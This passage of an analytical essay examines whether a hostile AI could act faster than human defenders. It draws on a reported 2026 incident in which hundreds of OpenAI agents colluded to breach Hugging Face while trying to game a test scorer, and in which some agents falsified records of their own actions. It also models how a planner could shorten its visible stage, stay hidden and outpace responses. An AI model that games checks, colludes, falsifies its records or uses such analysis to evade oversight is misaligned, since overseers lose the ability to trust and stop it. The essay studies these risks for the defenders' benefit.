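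The two companies took a week to connect what each knew about the attack. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it didn't know which model was behind the attack. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face again to ask it to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected. OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack, and so discovered that its own agents were the attackers (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

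If they had shared their findings with each other on 13 July, OpenAI could probably have stopped the agents from taking over its research cluster. Not knowing who was responsible could also have been dangerous. Schneier on Security suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Between 16 and 20 July, the public evidence did not rule out that such a model was responsible.

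Hugging Face used AI in its investigation to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it estimated would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an openly available model on its own computers, and now advises other defenders to have one ready before an incident. Having to find and set up such a model during an attack would add to R.

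### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two work at METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be misaligned. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the July message board and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

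The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. They estimate the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some records of their own actions. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

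There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

Their findings therefore provide good evidence about the agents but little about the defenders. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation, the later attack on its own systems, and checking the claims in its technical report. OpenAI is the only source for when its staff noticed something and what they decided to do about it.

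METR and Redwood took no payment for the work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the cases they point out.

### Would better monitoring have caught the agents in time?

OpenAI has since extended the monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It estimates that if the current system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. The blog post and the technical report make this claim in identical words, but neither includes the time of the alarm or the number of false alarms the system would have raised.

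The technical report's timeline narrows the estimate. If "the breach" means the first loss of confidential data, at 04:38 on 11 July, the alarm would have come before 04:38 on 10 July, at most 52 hours after the agents regained internet access. If it means the first command that agents ran on a Hugging Face machine, the alarm could have come about 11 hours later. In both cases the security team would have had more than 24 hours before the breach. Staff who needed five and a half hours to start stopping the runs would have had at least 18 hours to spare.

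OpenAI's staff should now be faster than that. When they receive one of the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before the incident, they could apparently let a run continue unless they saw a reason to stop it.

The estimate is probably too optimistic about future incidents. After the break-in, OpenAI used what it had learned to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The improved monitoring should therefore do well on that incident, but it may do worse on agents that misbehave in a new way.

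OpenAI's estimate also ends at the alert and leaves out how staff respond. On 27 June, staff received an alert, understood correctly what the agents were doing, and let them continue. Somebody who believes that hacking is normal during a hacking test might still dismiss the next alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI is writing clearer rules about which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a run. It is also working on a system that would end a run automatically if nobody responded to an alert. That would help on a Saturday night, but it would not have changed the decision in June, because staff did respond.

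### How close was it to something worse?

The agents searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the automated scorer that they expected to grade their test. Within hours of setting up the July message board, they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they thought the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the break-in could not have improved their results.

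This limits what the case can show about a takeover. The agents tried to deceive the scorer, but in the reasoning that the investigators read, they were not trying to deceive people. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would have had good reason to avoid overloading a service and causing an outage. A deliberate plan would therefore probably have a shorter V than this incident, and defenders might need longer to detect it.

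On the other hand, the defences were weaker than usual. OpenAI later found that running its models with the instructions and software its customers get could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Staff would surely also have reacted differently to the June alert if they had been expecting an attack.

A data theft and a takeover also have different points of no return. The theft of Hugging Face's data passed its point between 11 and 13 July, but there is no sign that the agents came near the one for a takeover. OpenAI was still able to switch them off on 19 July.

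Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, was nevertheless alarmed. Writing in a personal capacity, she took as her starting point the typical cheating that AI companies had reported six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit the tests it had to pass. From that starting point, the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She cited the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their projects were and how far they went to falsify records.

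Cotra thought that within another six months, AI agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The operation could draw in newer models as the company built them and weaken the systems meant to detect it. If the company meanwhile handed over more of its work to AI, the operation might come to control the company, and governments might by then depend on the company's products. She also warned that later agents could hide their tracks better, so people might not get such a clear warning again. The plan's V would then shrink, while the company's own work kept the plan moving.

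Her percentage is a judgement about the agents' behaviour, not a measure of how much of a takeover plan they had completed. The incident gives some support to the early steps of her scenario, since the agents cooperated in secret for days and obtained credentials for a monitoring tool. It provides no evidence about the last step, from controlling a company to overpowering governments.

The security engineer Marius Horatau takes nearly the opposite view, calling the incident "a major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result". Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that OpenAI isolated the agents from one another but gave them all access to the same network-connected service. Engineers have known for decades to expect such barriers to fail and to limit the damage in advance. Hugging Face partly agrees. In passages quoted in *A technical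 timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company describes its weaknesses as familiar ones that a capable human could have found. It adds that the agents tried so many approaches at once that the successful one was hard to pick out from the failures.

In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that OpenAI treats its problem as mostly ordinary when it is not.

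Horatau is probably right that OpenAI took so long because of ordinary mistakes, which explain the missing monitors, the misjudged alert and the knowledge that never reached the right people. But an AI attempting a takeover would also face organisations that make ordinary mistakes, so this explanation isn't very reassuring. Bad design also doesn't explain why hundreds of agents chose to work together on an attack that some of them recognised was outside their task. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that, in the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had also hacked real systems during testing.

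## The OODA loop: acting faster than an opponent can react

A response can arrive in time and still fail because the situation it was right for has changed. For example, OpenAI rebuilt its shared service six days before the breach at Hugging Face, but its agents were soon back on the internet.

Military writers often discuss this problem using the OODA loop, a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot John Boyd (1927–1997) developed the idea in briefings from the 1970s onwards. Many people know it as the rule that whoever completes the loop fastest wins. If that were true, an AI that thought much faster than people could beat them even if they detected its plan early.

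### What Boyd meant by the loop

Boyd wrote very little for publication, but his slides were published after his death as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). An engineer on call for a computer network, for example, goes through the loop's four stages when she observes an alert, orients herself by working out what it means, decides what to do, and acts. Her action changes the network, which gives her something new to observe.

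Boyd thought orientation was the most important stage, because it "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". It depends on a person's culture, inherited traits and past experience, as well as on new information. The OpenAI staff who let the test run continue in June had observed it accurately but misjudged what they saw, so going through the loop faster would only have led them to the wrong decision sooner.

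The loop is usually drawn as a circle of four boxes. Boyd was still describing a simple sequence in 1989, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* on Slightly East of New, a blog by his colleague Chet Richards. In early 1995, Boyd mailed Richards a pencil sketch of a more complicated version and asked him to turn it into a computer graphic. According to *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), on the same blog, the two repeatedly discussed the arrows inside the orientation box, including which way they should point.

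Boyd's finished diagram has several paths that the circle leaves out. One runs from orientation back to observation, since people tend to look for what they expect to see. Another runs from orientation straight to action, as when an experienced driver brakes without first deciding to. Other paths carry the results of decisions and actions back to observation. Boyd also labelled the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test", so people act partly to find out whether they have understood the situation.

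A side can get faster through practice as well as quicker thought, because practice lets it take the path that skips the decision. Giving an engineer advance permission to suspend an AI system has a similar effect.

An organisation also has many loops, and Boyd noted that they get slower towards the top, where commanders have more to consider. He admired how the German army's senior officers set the aim and let junior officers choose how to achieve it, so that the junior officers could act at their own pace without waiting for headquarters.

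### Two ways to be faster

Boyd advised pilots to work at a faster tempo than their opponents or, "better yet", to get inside the opponents' loop. Richards (2018) quotes a definition of getting inside the loop as the ability to "change the situation faster than the opponent could comprehend". The opponent's picture of events then stops matching what is happening, so he overreacts to some things and ignores others.

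Boyd wanted to shorten the time his own side took to complete the loop and lengthen the enemy's. Doing many things at once slows the enemy down because it has more to sort through before responding. Hugging Face had this problem during the agents' attack.

Speed can bring two advantages that people often confuse. The first is finishing before any response arrives, which the timely-detection test measures. The second is changing the situation so often that each response is out of date when it arrives. The second advantage can help a planner even when its opponents have already detected the plan and have plenty of time left.

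One of Boyd's early examples is an Israeli raid in 1976, presumably the rescue of hostages from Entebbe airport in Uganda. The commandos left less than two hours after landing, before the Ugandan army could mount an effective response. Another is the German invasion of France in 1940, which lasted about six weeks. The French had time to respond repeatedly, but their orders were often out of date because the front had already moved.

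### A response that arrives three changes late

Suppose an opponent needs 10 days for each cycle, from observing the situation to putting a countermeasure into effect. The planner changes the situation every 3 days, and a countermeasure works only against the situation it was designed for. Situation 1 begins on day 0, situation 2 on day 3, and so on.

| Opponent observes | Situation observed | Response lands | Situation by then | Changes behind |
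|---|---|---|---|---|
| day 0 | 1 | day 10 | 4 | 3 |
| day 10 | 4 | day 20 | 7 | 3 |
| day 20 | 7 | day 30 | 11 | 4 |

If the plan is visible for 40 days (V = 40), and the defenders detect it immediately (D = 0) and take 10 days to respond (R = 10), they should win easily, but all three of their responses miss. Comparing V with D + R assumes that the response works, and an AI can make that assumption false by acting faster than the defenders can react.

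Halving the cycle to 5 days would not help, because every response would still be one or two changes behind. The opponent benefits only once the cycle is shorter than 3 days. If cycles start at random moments, a third of responses arrive before the next change with a 2-day cycle, and two thirds do with a 1-day cycle.

Real changes would be less regular. If they came at random, 3 days apart on average, the chance that the situation stayed the same throughout a 10-day cycle would be e^(−10/3), or about 4%. That chance would be 19% for a 5-day cycle and 51% for a 2-day cycle, so every improvement in speed would help a little.

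Not every change will ruin a response. If each has a 30% chance of doing so, a response that is three changes behind works with probability 0.7³, or 34%. If the planner in the invented plan could keep the defenders three changes behind, and they had time for only one attempt, their chance of stopping the plan would fall from 86% to about 30%.

Defenders can choose responses that are hard for an attacker to get around by changing its approach. Blocking one weakness in a network is a narrow response, and it fails when the attacker finds another. A broader response is to switch off the computers the attacker is running on, which works whichever weakness it is using, unless it has already moved elsewhere. OpenAI tried the narrow response when it rebuilt the service and the broad one when it stopped the test runs. Broad responses usually make false alarms more disruptive.

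Staying ahead also gets riskier the longer the plan takes. An opponent with a 10-day cycle can't respond to a plan that finishes in 9 days, but it can respond six times to one that takes 60 days. If each response has a 10% chance of working by luck, the chance that at least one of the six works is 47%.

Some changes also delay the plan. Step B of the invented plan is 12 days of physical work. A planner that abandoned it after 3 days and started again somewhere else would lose those 3 days, and one that did so every 3 days would never finish. Each restart makes V longer. Staying ahead is therefore easiest where changes are quick, as they often are with software, and hardest where the planner needs something large to stay in one place.

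### From a faster loop to victory

The argument that the faster side wins can be written as four premises:

1. Faster thinking makes the whole loop faster.
2. Each extra turn of the loop improves the faster side's position.
3. The slower side cannot respond in a way that matters.
4. What is true of fighter pilots is true of institutions.

The first premise is weaker when observing and acting take physical time. If an AI spends 6 days of a 10-day cycle waiting for information and carrying out its decision, thinking instantly would only shorten the cycle to 6 days, which is too slow against an opponent who changes the situation every 3 days. The premise holds much better for an AI working entirely inside computer networks, where it can observe and act in seconds.

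The second premise fails if the faster side is acting on bad information. Each turn then takes it further in the wrong direction, and it may have to spend later turns undoing earlier ones. Greenwood and Hoffman, Marine officers who admire Boyd, argue in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* that strategy is less about deciding quickly than about understanding the right problem. A fast planner can test more guesses and correct its mistakes sooner, which helps if mistakes do little damage and results come back quickly. But humans might shut down a hostile AI after its first bad guess if it is still weak enough to be switched off.

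The air war in Korea, Boyd's best-known example, is a problem for the last two premises. The American F-86 Sabre and the Soviet-built MiG-15 were roughly equal on paper, but the US Air Force reported ten victories for every Sabre it lost. Boyd's explanation was that American pilots could go through the loop faster, because the Sabre's bubble canopy gave them a better view and its hydraulic controls let them switch between manoeuvres more quickly.

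Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* collects later estimates of the ratio, from about 1.1 to 8.2 victories per loss. One estimate puts it at 5.8 overall, but only 1.4 against the two best Soviet divisions and 9.1 against everyone else. The Sabre had the same canopy in both cases, so pilot skill seems to explain much more than aircraft design. Some MiGs also crashed because they became unstable at very high speed. American pilots shot down others during take-off and landing, when the MiG pilots had little chance to complete an OODA loop.

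Robinson adds that the MiG pilots were there mainly to stop bombers and on most days chose not to fight the Sabres. One of the historians he cites says the MiG pilots kept the Americans from bombing North Korea at will. The objection to the third premise is that a slower side can sometimes do well by refusing a contest it would lose.

In the early 1980s, when an army critic questioned the Korean evidence, Boyd answered that the idea had really come from flight tests of two prototype fighters. That may be true, but it doesn't replace the lost evidence. Robinson still considers the loop a useful tool, though not an adequate explanation of what happened in Korea.

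The fourth premise would be doubtful even if the Korean figures were right. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) summarises the critics, including James Hasik and Jim Storr. They argue that the loop offers little that is new or useful outside tactical fights such as air combat, for example in a civil war or a nuclear crisis. Others say it is too vague to test. A pilot is one person watching one opponent, but a government has many departments that notice different things and can act separately. A planner therefore has to outpace the quickest department that can stop it.

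Frans Osinga, a Dutch officer and professor who wrote the best-known study of Boyd's ideas, replies that the critics have misunderstood Boyd. According to Johnson's account of the reply, Boyd was offering an analogy for how commanders and organisations adapt, not a tested theory of victory. In its description of Osinga's *Science, Strategy and War*, the publisher also calls the reading in which the fastest side wins "incomplete". This is a reasonable defence of Boyd, but it means that his analogy can help people think about an AI takeover without establishing that a faster AI would win.

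### Putting AI into the loop

Armed forces hope AI will make their own loops faster. Johnson cites a 2022 US Defense Department report that proposes using AI to interpret information from every part of a battlefield and act before an adversary can. Writers in the Chinese army's newspaper expect AI to automate the loop and increasingly replace human judgement. In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, Daniels (2021) questions the emphasis on speed and points out that rival powers can get similar technology. If both sides speed up equally, neither gains the advantage Boyd had in mind.

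Johnson's main objection is that these plans neglect orientation. He argues that machines trained on past data cope badly with new situations, which are common in war. This part of his argument is weaker now, because the OpenAI agents of 2026 found their way through networks they had never seen and changed their approach when something failed. Defenders would be unwise to count on new situations confusing a hostile AI.

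His point about people has held up better. Under stress and time pressure, people are more likely to accept a machine's recommendations, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A company could respond faster by letting an AI monitor interpret every alert, but if the monitor mistook a hostile plan for routine work, the staff might accept its interpretation within seconds.

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) uses economics to argue that as AI makes prediction easier, the good data and judgement people need alongside it become more valuable. By judgement, they mean knowing what you want and how much you would give up for it. Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, summarises their model of a decision as data, prediction, judgement and action, which is close to Boyd's four stages. If only prediction gets faster, the other three stages limit the speed of the loop. Goldfarb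 and Lindsay also expect opponents to attack each other's data and judgement. They predict that wars fought with AI will bring uncertainty and "organizational friction" instead of quick robotic victories.

Their argument is about armies that use AI as a tool. A hostile AI would have its own goals, so it wouldn't need to wait for a general or a minister to tell it what to value. The defenders would still have to wait, so the need for human judgement would slow down only them. The argument about data applies to both sides, since a planner that depends on knowing what people are doing can be wrong about it.

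Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, examine an AI agent's own loop. The agent observes by reading web pages, documents and the output of other software, any of which an adversary may have written. Language models can't reliably separate instructions they should follow from text they should only read, so an adversary can insert its own instructions. Boyd's pilots tried to get inside an enemy's loop by being quicker, but this adversary is already inside because it supplies the observations, so Raghavan and Schneier call the agent's speed "irrelevant".

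Speed may even do harm, because a faster loop leaves less time for checking. Raghavan and Schneier suggest that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. Checking everything it reads makes an agent slow, so an agent that is both fast and smart cannot do so. They do not prove this, and a designer might find a tolerable compromise, such as checking only the actions that would be hard to undo.

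If they are right, a hostile AI that acts very quickly may be easy to mislead, which gives slower defenders a way to compete. But the defenders' AI monitors have the same weakness, and the hostile AI would write much of what those monitors read. The paper also warns that somebody could tamper with a model's training data and exploit the result years later. Such a plan would have a very long hidden stage and a very short visible one, and it would not need a fast loop until the last moment.

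### How good is the evidence for each advantage?

Erich Hartmann, a German fighter pilot in the Second World War, had a four-step cycle decades before Boyd. He had 352 official victories, the most of any pilot. Robinson describes his method as see, decide, attack, break. Hartmann attacked only when he expected to surprise the other pilot, and left immediately afterwards. If the other pilot saw him coming, Hartmann pulled away and waited, which he called taking a coffee break. He thought turning dogfights were dangerous and a waste of time.

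Robinson contrasts Hartmann's approach with Boyd's loop, which was a way to win dogfights. Hartmann tried to finish an attack before his opponent could react, and he broke off whenever he would have had to keep outpacing him. He flew 1,404 missions, so his victory total also reflects an unusual number of chances. But a patient planner could still learn from him to act only when the visible part of a plan will be over before anyone can respond.

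The best evidence that an attacker can stay ahead of an opponent's reactions comes from land warfare. Boyd's slides list twelve successful fast armoured offensives between 1939 and 1973 and five unsuccessful ones. The successes include Germany's conquests of Poland and France, but Russia appears on both lists. The German army advanced hundreds of miles there in 1941, but the Soviet Union stopped it that winter, having kept enough land, people and industry to survive months of late responses. Boyd chose the cases himself, so these counts don't show how often such offensives succeed.

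The arguments and evidence do not all support the same advantage:

| Argument or evidence | Finishing first | Staying ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hartmann's surprise attacks | Supports it | He avoided needing it |
| Sabres against MiGs in Korea | Some support, from the attacks on aircraft taking off and landing | Weak support, now that the 10-to-1 ratio has collapsed |
| Fast armoured offensives | Little support, as most lasted for weeks | Supports it, but less against an enemy that can survive early losses |
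| Faster thinking | Supports it if few of the visible steps are physical | Supports it if observing and acting are also quick |
| Goldfarb and Lindsay on judgement | Supports it against defenders who must wait for human decisions | The same, but the planner also needs good data throughout |
| Raghavan and Schneier on AI agents | Supports it, because an attack can succeed before anyone checks | Counts against it, because every new observation is a chance to be misled |

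The case for finishing before defenders can respond is stronger than the case for staying ahead of their responses. Finishing first requires one short visible stage, and it works even if the AI would lose any longer contest. To stay ahead, the AI has to keep understanding a situation that its own actions are changing, while defenders need only one response that still suits the situation when it takes effect. An AI whose plan fails the timely-detection test could still win by staying ahead, particularly if all its work is in software and its opponents can only block one weakness at a time. It would be much harder to outpace defenders who have already prepared a way to shut down everything it runs on.

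## What faster thinking changes, and what it does not

Faster thinking shortens a plan's thinking steps but not its physical ones. So the more of the visible stage is physical, the less an AI's speed helps it finish before humans respond.

### A formula for speed

Suppose the critical path of the visible stage contains C days of thinking, measured at human speed, and P days of physical work. A planner that thinks s times as fast as a human finishes the thinking in C/s days, while the physical work still takes P days:

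V = C/s + P

The planner outruns its defenders if this is less than D + R. Subtracting P from both sides gives

C/s < D + R − P

and, provided that the right-hand side is positive,

s > C/(D + R − P)

If the physical work (P) takes at least as long as humans need to detect the plan (D) and stop it (R), the plan will be visible long enough for them to stop it, however fast the AI thinks.

In the invented plan, the two thinking steps take 8 days at human speed, step B takes 12 and the defenders need 15. To finish in under 15 days, the planner therefore has to think more than about 2.7 times as fast as a human (8/(15 − 12)). The last column of the table uses the exponential formula from the timely-detection test.

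| Speed factor | Visible duration | Detection always takes 5 days | Detection takes 5 days on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 days | defenders stop it | 86% chance of stopping it |
| 2 | 16 days | defenders stop it | 70% |
| 3 | 14.7 days | plan succeeds | 61% |
| 10 | 12.8 days | plan succeeds | 43% |
| 100 | 12.1 days | plan succeeds | 34% |
| 1 million | 12.0 days | plan succeeds | 33% |

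The first tenfold increase in speed halves the defenders' chance of success. Further increases, up to a million times human speed, lower it by only another 10 percentage points. Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits how fast the whole job can get done.

If detection and response times are fixed, the AI's thinking speed decides the outcome only when defenders need between 12 and 20 days to stop the plan. Defenders who need less time stop even an infinitely fast planner, and those who need more lose even to one that thinks at human speed. The argument that an AI would win because it thinks so fast is therefore incomplete without estimates of how long the defenders take and how much physical work the plan requires.

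The answer also depends on how people sort steps into thinking and waiting. Much of what looks like thinking includes waiting, such as for an experiment to finish or an email reply. If one of the 8 thinking days is really waiting, C is 7 and P is 13, and the threshold rises from 2.7 to 3.5. If three days are really waiting, P is 15 and no increase in thinking speed is enough.

Faster thinking can also change which chain is the critical path. In this example, the side chain of 9 physical days never determines V, because step B alone takes longer. But if the side chain took 14 days, it would become the critical path once the planner was more than four times as fast as a human, and V would stay at 14 days however much faster the planner became. In a larger plan, V is the largest C/s + P of any chain.

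### What happens to the hidden stage

At ten times human speed, the whole plan takes about 125 days instead of 384. Nearly all of the reduction is in the hidden stage, which shrinks from 364 days to 112. The visible stage shrinks by only 7.2 days, so the change in total length greatly overstates how much time the defenders lose.

The other 252 days are saved in the hidden stage, so they do not directly affect the comparison, but they leave less time for a leak. At a leak rate of 1% a week, the chance of discovery in the hidden stage falls from 41% to 15%. Counting both stages, the defenders' chance of stopping the plan falls from 92% to 51%. If the hidden stage had kept its original length, that chance would have fallen only to 66%. Leaks caused by the planner's actions would be as likely as before.

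The planner could also keep the long hidden stage and use it to prepare better. In the original 364 days, it could do as much thinking as a human does in 2,800 days, instead of 280. It might find its mistakes, or a way to do some of the visible work out of sight.

Suppose the AI moves four of step B's 12 days into the hidden stage. At s = 10, the main chain then takes 8.8 days, so the 9-day side chain becomes the critical path. The response takes 10 days, so the defenders have no chance of stopping the plan. If the AI had infinite speed but moved no work, they would have a 33% chance. A human-speed planner could move the same four days but would gain less, since the defenders would still have a 70% chance.

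Nobody knows how often an AI would find such a rearrangement by thinking more. Some physical work is conspicuous whenever it is done, so doing it earlier only makes the visible stage start earlier.

### How fast do AI systems think?

Estimates of s run from less than 1 to many millions, mostly because people measure different things. The largest come from comparing hardware. Brain cells typically fire 1 to 100 times a second, while an AI chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, at least ten million times as often.

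*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024) explains why this comparison is misleading. A language model works by multiplying large grids of numbers, and each multiplication takes at least 100,000 clock ticks if the chip is to work efficiently. The model must do about 200 in a row to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. That limited the models of early 2024 to about 50 tokens a second. A chip can serve many users at once, but within one answer the model can't start a token until it has finished the one before, so generating text has its own critical path.

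A commenter who works on AI chips replied that purpose-built hardware could run a model about a million times as fast as a brain. The commenter estimated that this would take more than 2,000 times as much hardware as a leading model was rumoured to use at the time. Another participant called the idea speculative. A planner that needed such a machine would first have to get somebody to build it, which would add days of physical work and be hard to hide.

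The leading models still write at about the speed that Erdil calculated. For two models released in September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 55 to 69 tokens a second, depending on the setting, and its *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* lists 71. Customers can pay for more speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an option that is up to twice as fast at twice the price, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports a mode about 2.5 times as fast for Claude Opus 5. Specialised chips increase speed much more. Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025) cites a test in which an older, smaller model produced 1,500 tokens a second, and argues that even this is far from the physical limit.

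Another comment on Erdil's post equated 50 tokens a second with about 20 words a second, while a fast typist writes one. By that measure, s is already about 20. But typing is a small part of most people's work, and a model may write thousands of words of reasoning to reach a conclusion that a person reaches at a glance.

The time taken to finish a whole task is a better guide, and by that measure a planner that needs the most capable model can't also have the fastest. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* showed that the highest-scoring model took 41.5 minutes per task on a set of difficult tests, and the next nine took between 10 and 33 minutes. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists the quickest model, GPT-6 Luna on its low setting, at 0.6 minutes per task.

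Those figures have no human times to compare them with. Where researchers have made a comparison, s looks modest:

- eWeek's *AI Agents vs Human Workers* describes a study in which agents finished office tasks 88% faster than people but succeeded less often. If that means they took 88% less time, s was about 8.
- METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven of its own staff, working with an AI, finished coding tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as an experienced engineer would have without one.
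- METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) cites two surveys in which people estimated that AI had made them about two and four times as productive. Both surveys warn against relying on these figures.

The last two describe people and AI systems working together on tasks that people chose to give to an AI, so they are only a rough guide to a machine working alone. The speed advantage may disappear on difficult work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that agents often solve simple tasks faster than people but fall behind as tasks get harder.

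METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its "time horizon" is based on how long tasks take humans, and that it doesn't measure how long an AI can work or how long it needs. People sometimes mistake it for a measure of speed.

Failures lower s as well. An agent that works eight times as fast as a person but succeeds only half the time needs two attempts on average, so its effective speed is four times a person's. In a visible stage, the failed attempt might also reveal the plan.

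All this suggests that AI systems are about 2 to 20 times as fast as people at work they do well, and perhaps slower than people at work they do badly. The ratio will probably rise even if text generation doesn't get faster, because newer models often need less time to do the same work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, compared with 75 for an earlier model. In a coding test by the web software project Ruby on Rails (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 matched Claude Opus 5's score in 5.4 minutes per run instead of 9.7. Steinhardt (2023) predicted in *What will GPT-2030 look like* that a leading model of 2030 would process words five times as fast as a person, with a range from 0.5 to 20, and that paying more for computing could raise the figure to 125.

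Running many copies of an AI can have the same effect as running one copy faster. A hundred copies can read a hundred documents in the time one copy takes to read one. Extra copies help much less with a chain of reasoning in which each conclusion depends on the last.

For the invented plan, the uncertainty matters mainly at low values of s. The defenders' chance falls from 70% to 43% as s rises from 2 to 10, then only to 38% as s reaches 20.

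### A threat with almost no physical steps

When P is close to zero, speed matters far more. On 25 January 2003, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) called Slammer started infecting servers that ran Microsoft's database software. The worm did no thinking and had almost nothing to wait for. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

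Slammer carried no harmful payload, but its traffic overloaded networks, which put cash machines out of service and led airlines to cancel flights. Within an hour, many network operators were blocking it. This response was fast by human standards and relieved the networks, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it did nothing to limit the spread. The worm had infected nearly every machine it could long before the first operators acted. If it started from a single machine, it would have reached the first 1% of its 75,000 known victims in about 80 seconds. People who need an hour to respond can't stop something with a V of ten minutes, even if they notice it instantly.

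Even Slammer hit a physical limit after about three minutes, when its growth slowed because its copies were competing for the same network capacity. Defenders had a much better opportunity to stop it before it spread. Microsoft had released a patch before the weakness became public, but tens of thousands of machines still lacked it.

How quickly would defenders have to act to contain a worm? Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), answered this with simulations. Their "reaction time" covers detecting the worm, telling everyone who takes part in the defence, and activating it, so it is equivalent to D + R. They based the simulated worm on Code Red, which infected almost 360,000 machines in 2001, and described its growth with an equation from the study of epidemics:

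di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, and β is proportional to the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second. If β is 100 times as large, the worm gets from any share to any other in a hundredth of the time. This is the speed formula with P = 0, where V is C/s.

The simulated defenders could block infected machines one by one, or block all traffic that matched the worm's signature. To hold a worm like Code Red to 1% of the vulnerable machines for a day, they had to react within 20 minutes if they blocked machines and within 2 hours if they blocked by signature. Signature blocking allowed more time because a single example of the worm is enough to block every copy. Against a worm that tried addresses 100 times as fast, the deadline for signature blocking fell to about 2 minutes.

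These deadlines assume that the whole internet takes part in the response. In another simulation, only the 100 best-connected networks did. They could block about 99% of the routes between vulnerable machines, but a worm that tried addresses ten times as fast as Code Red still infected at least 18% of the machines through the remaining routes, even when the defenders reacted in under a second.

Slammer only infected machines. An AI that wanted to use the computers it controlled to gain control of anything else might face slower steps afterwards, so ten minutes is not an estimate of V for a takeover.

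### Why intruders have become faster

Human intruders now take some steps almost as quickly as a worm. In 2025, criminals who broke into a network took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to another, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026). That average is about as long as OpenAI now gives its staff to check a serious alert. A second CrowdStrike report (2026), published in August, describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

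Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into computer systems and then hand their access to another group. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Google Cloud (2026) concludes that this makes sorting alerts at human speed "obsolete".

The criminals became a thousand times faster by rearranging the work, not by thinking a thousand times faster. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, which leaves little to do at the hand-off. The invented planner did much the same when it moved four days of step B.

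One fast step doesn't necessarily make the whole plan fast. The hand-off pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Intruders still went unnoticed for a median of 14 days overall, and 122 days in espionage cases. These defenders would have gained more from noticing intruders sooner than from matching the speed of a 22-second hand-off. Security companies also have a commercial reason to emphasise how fast attackers are.

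### Does haste make a plan easier to notice?

A fast planner might expose itself by doing too much at once, as the OpenAI agents did when they overloaded a shared service. Slammer's traffic also made it conspicuous, but its investigators thought that people would probably have needed hours or days to identify it if it had been active for only ten minutes. In CrowdStrike's August report, alerts triggered by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people. This suggests that agents do set off alarms, but also that analysts have many more alarms to sort through.

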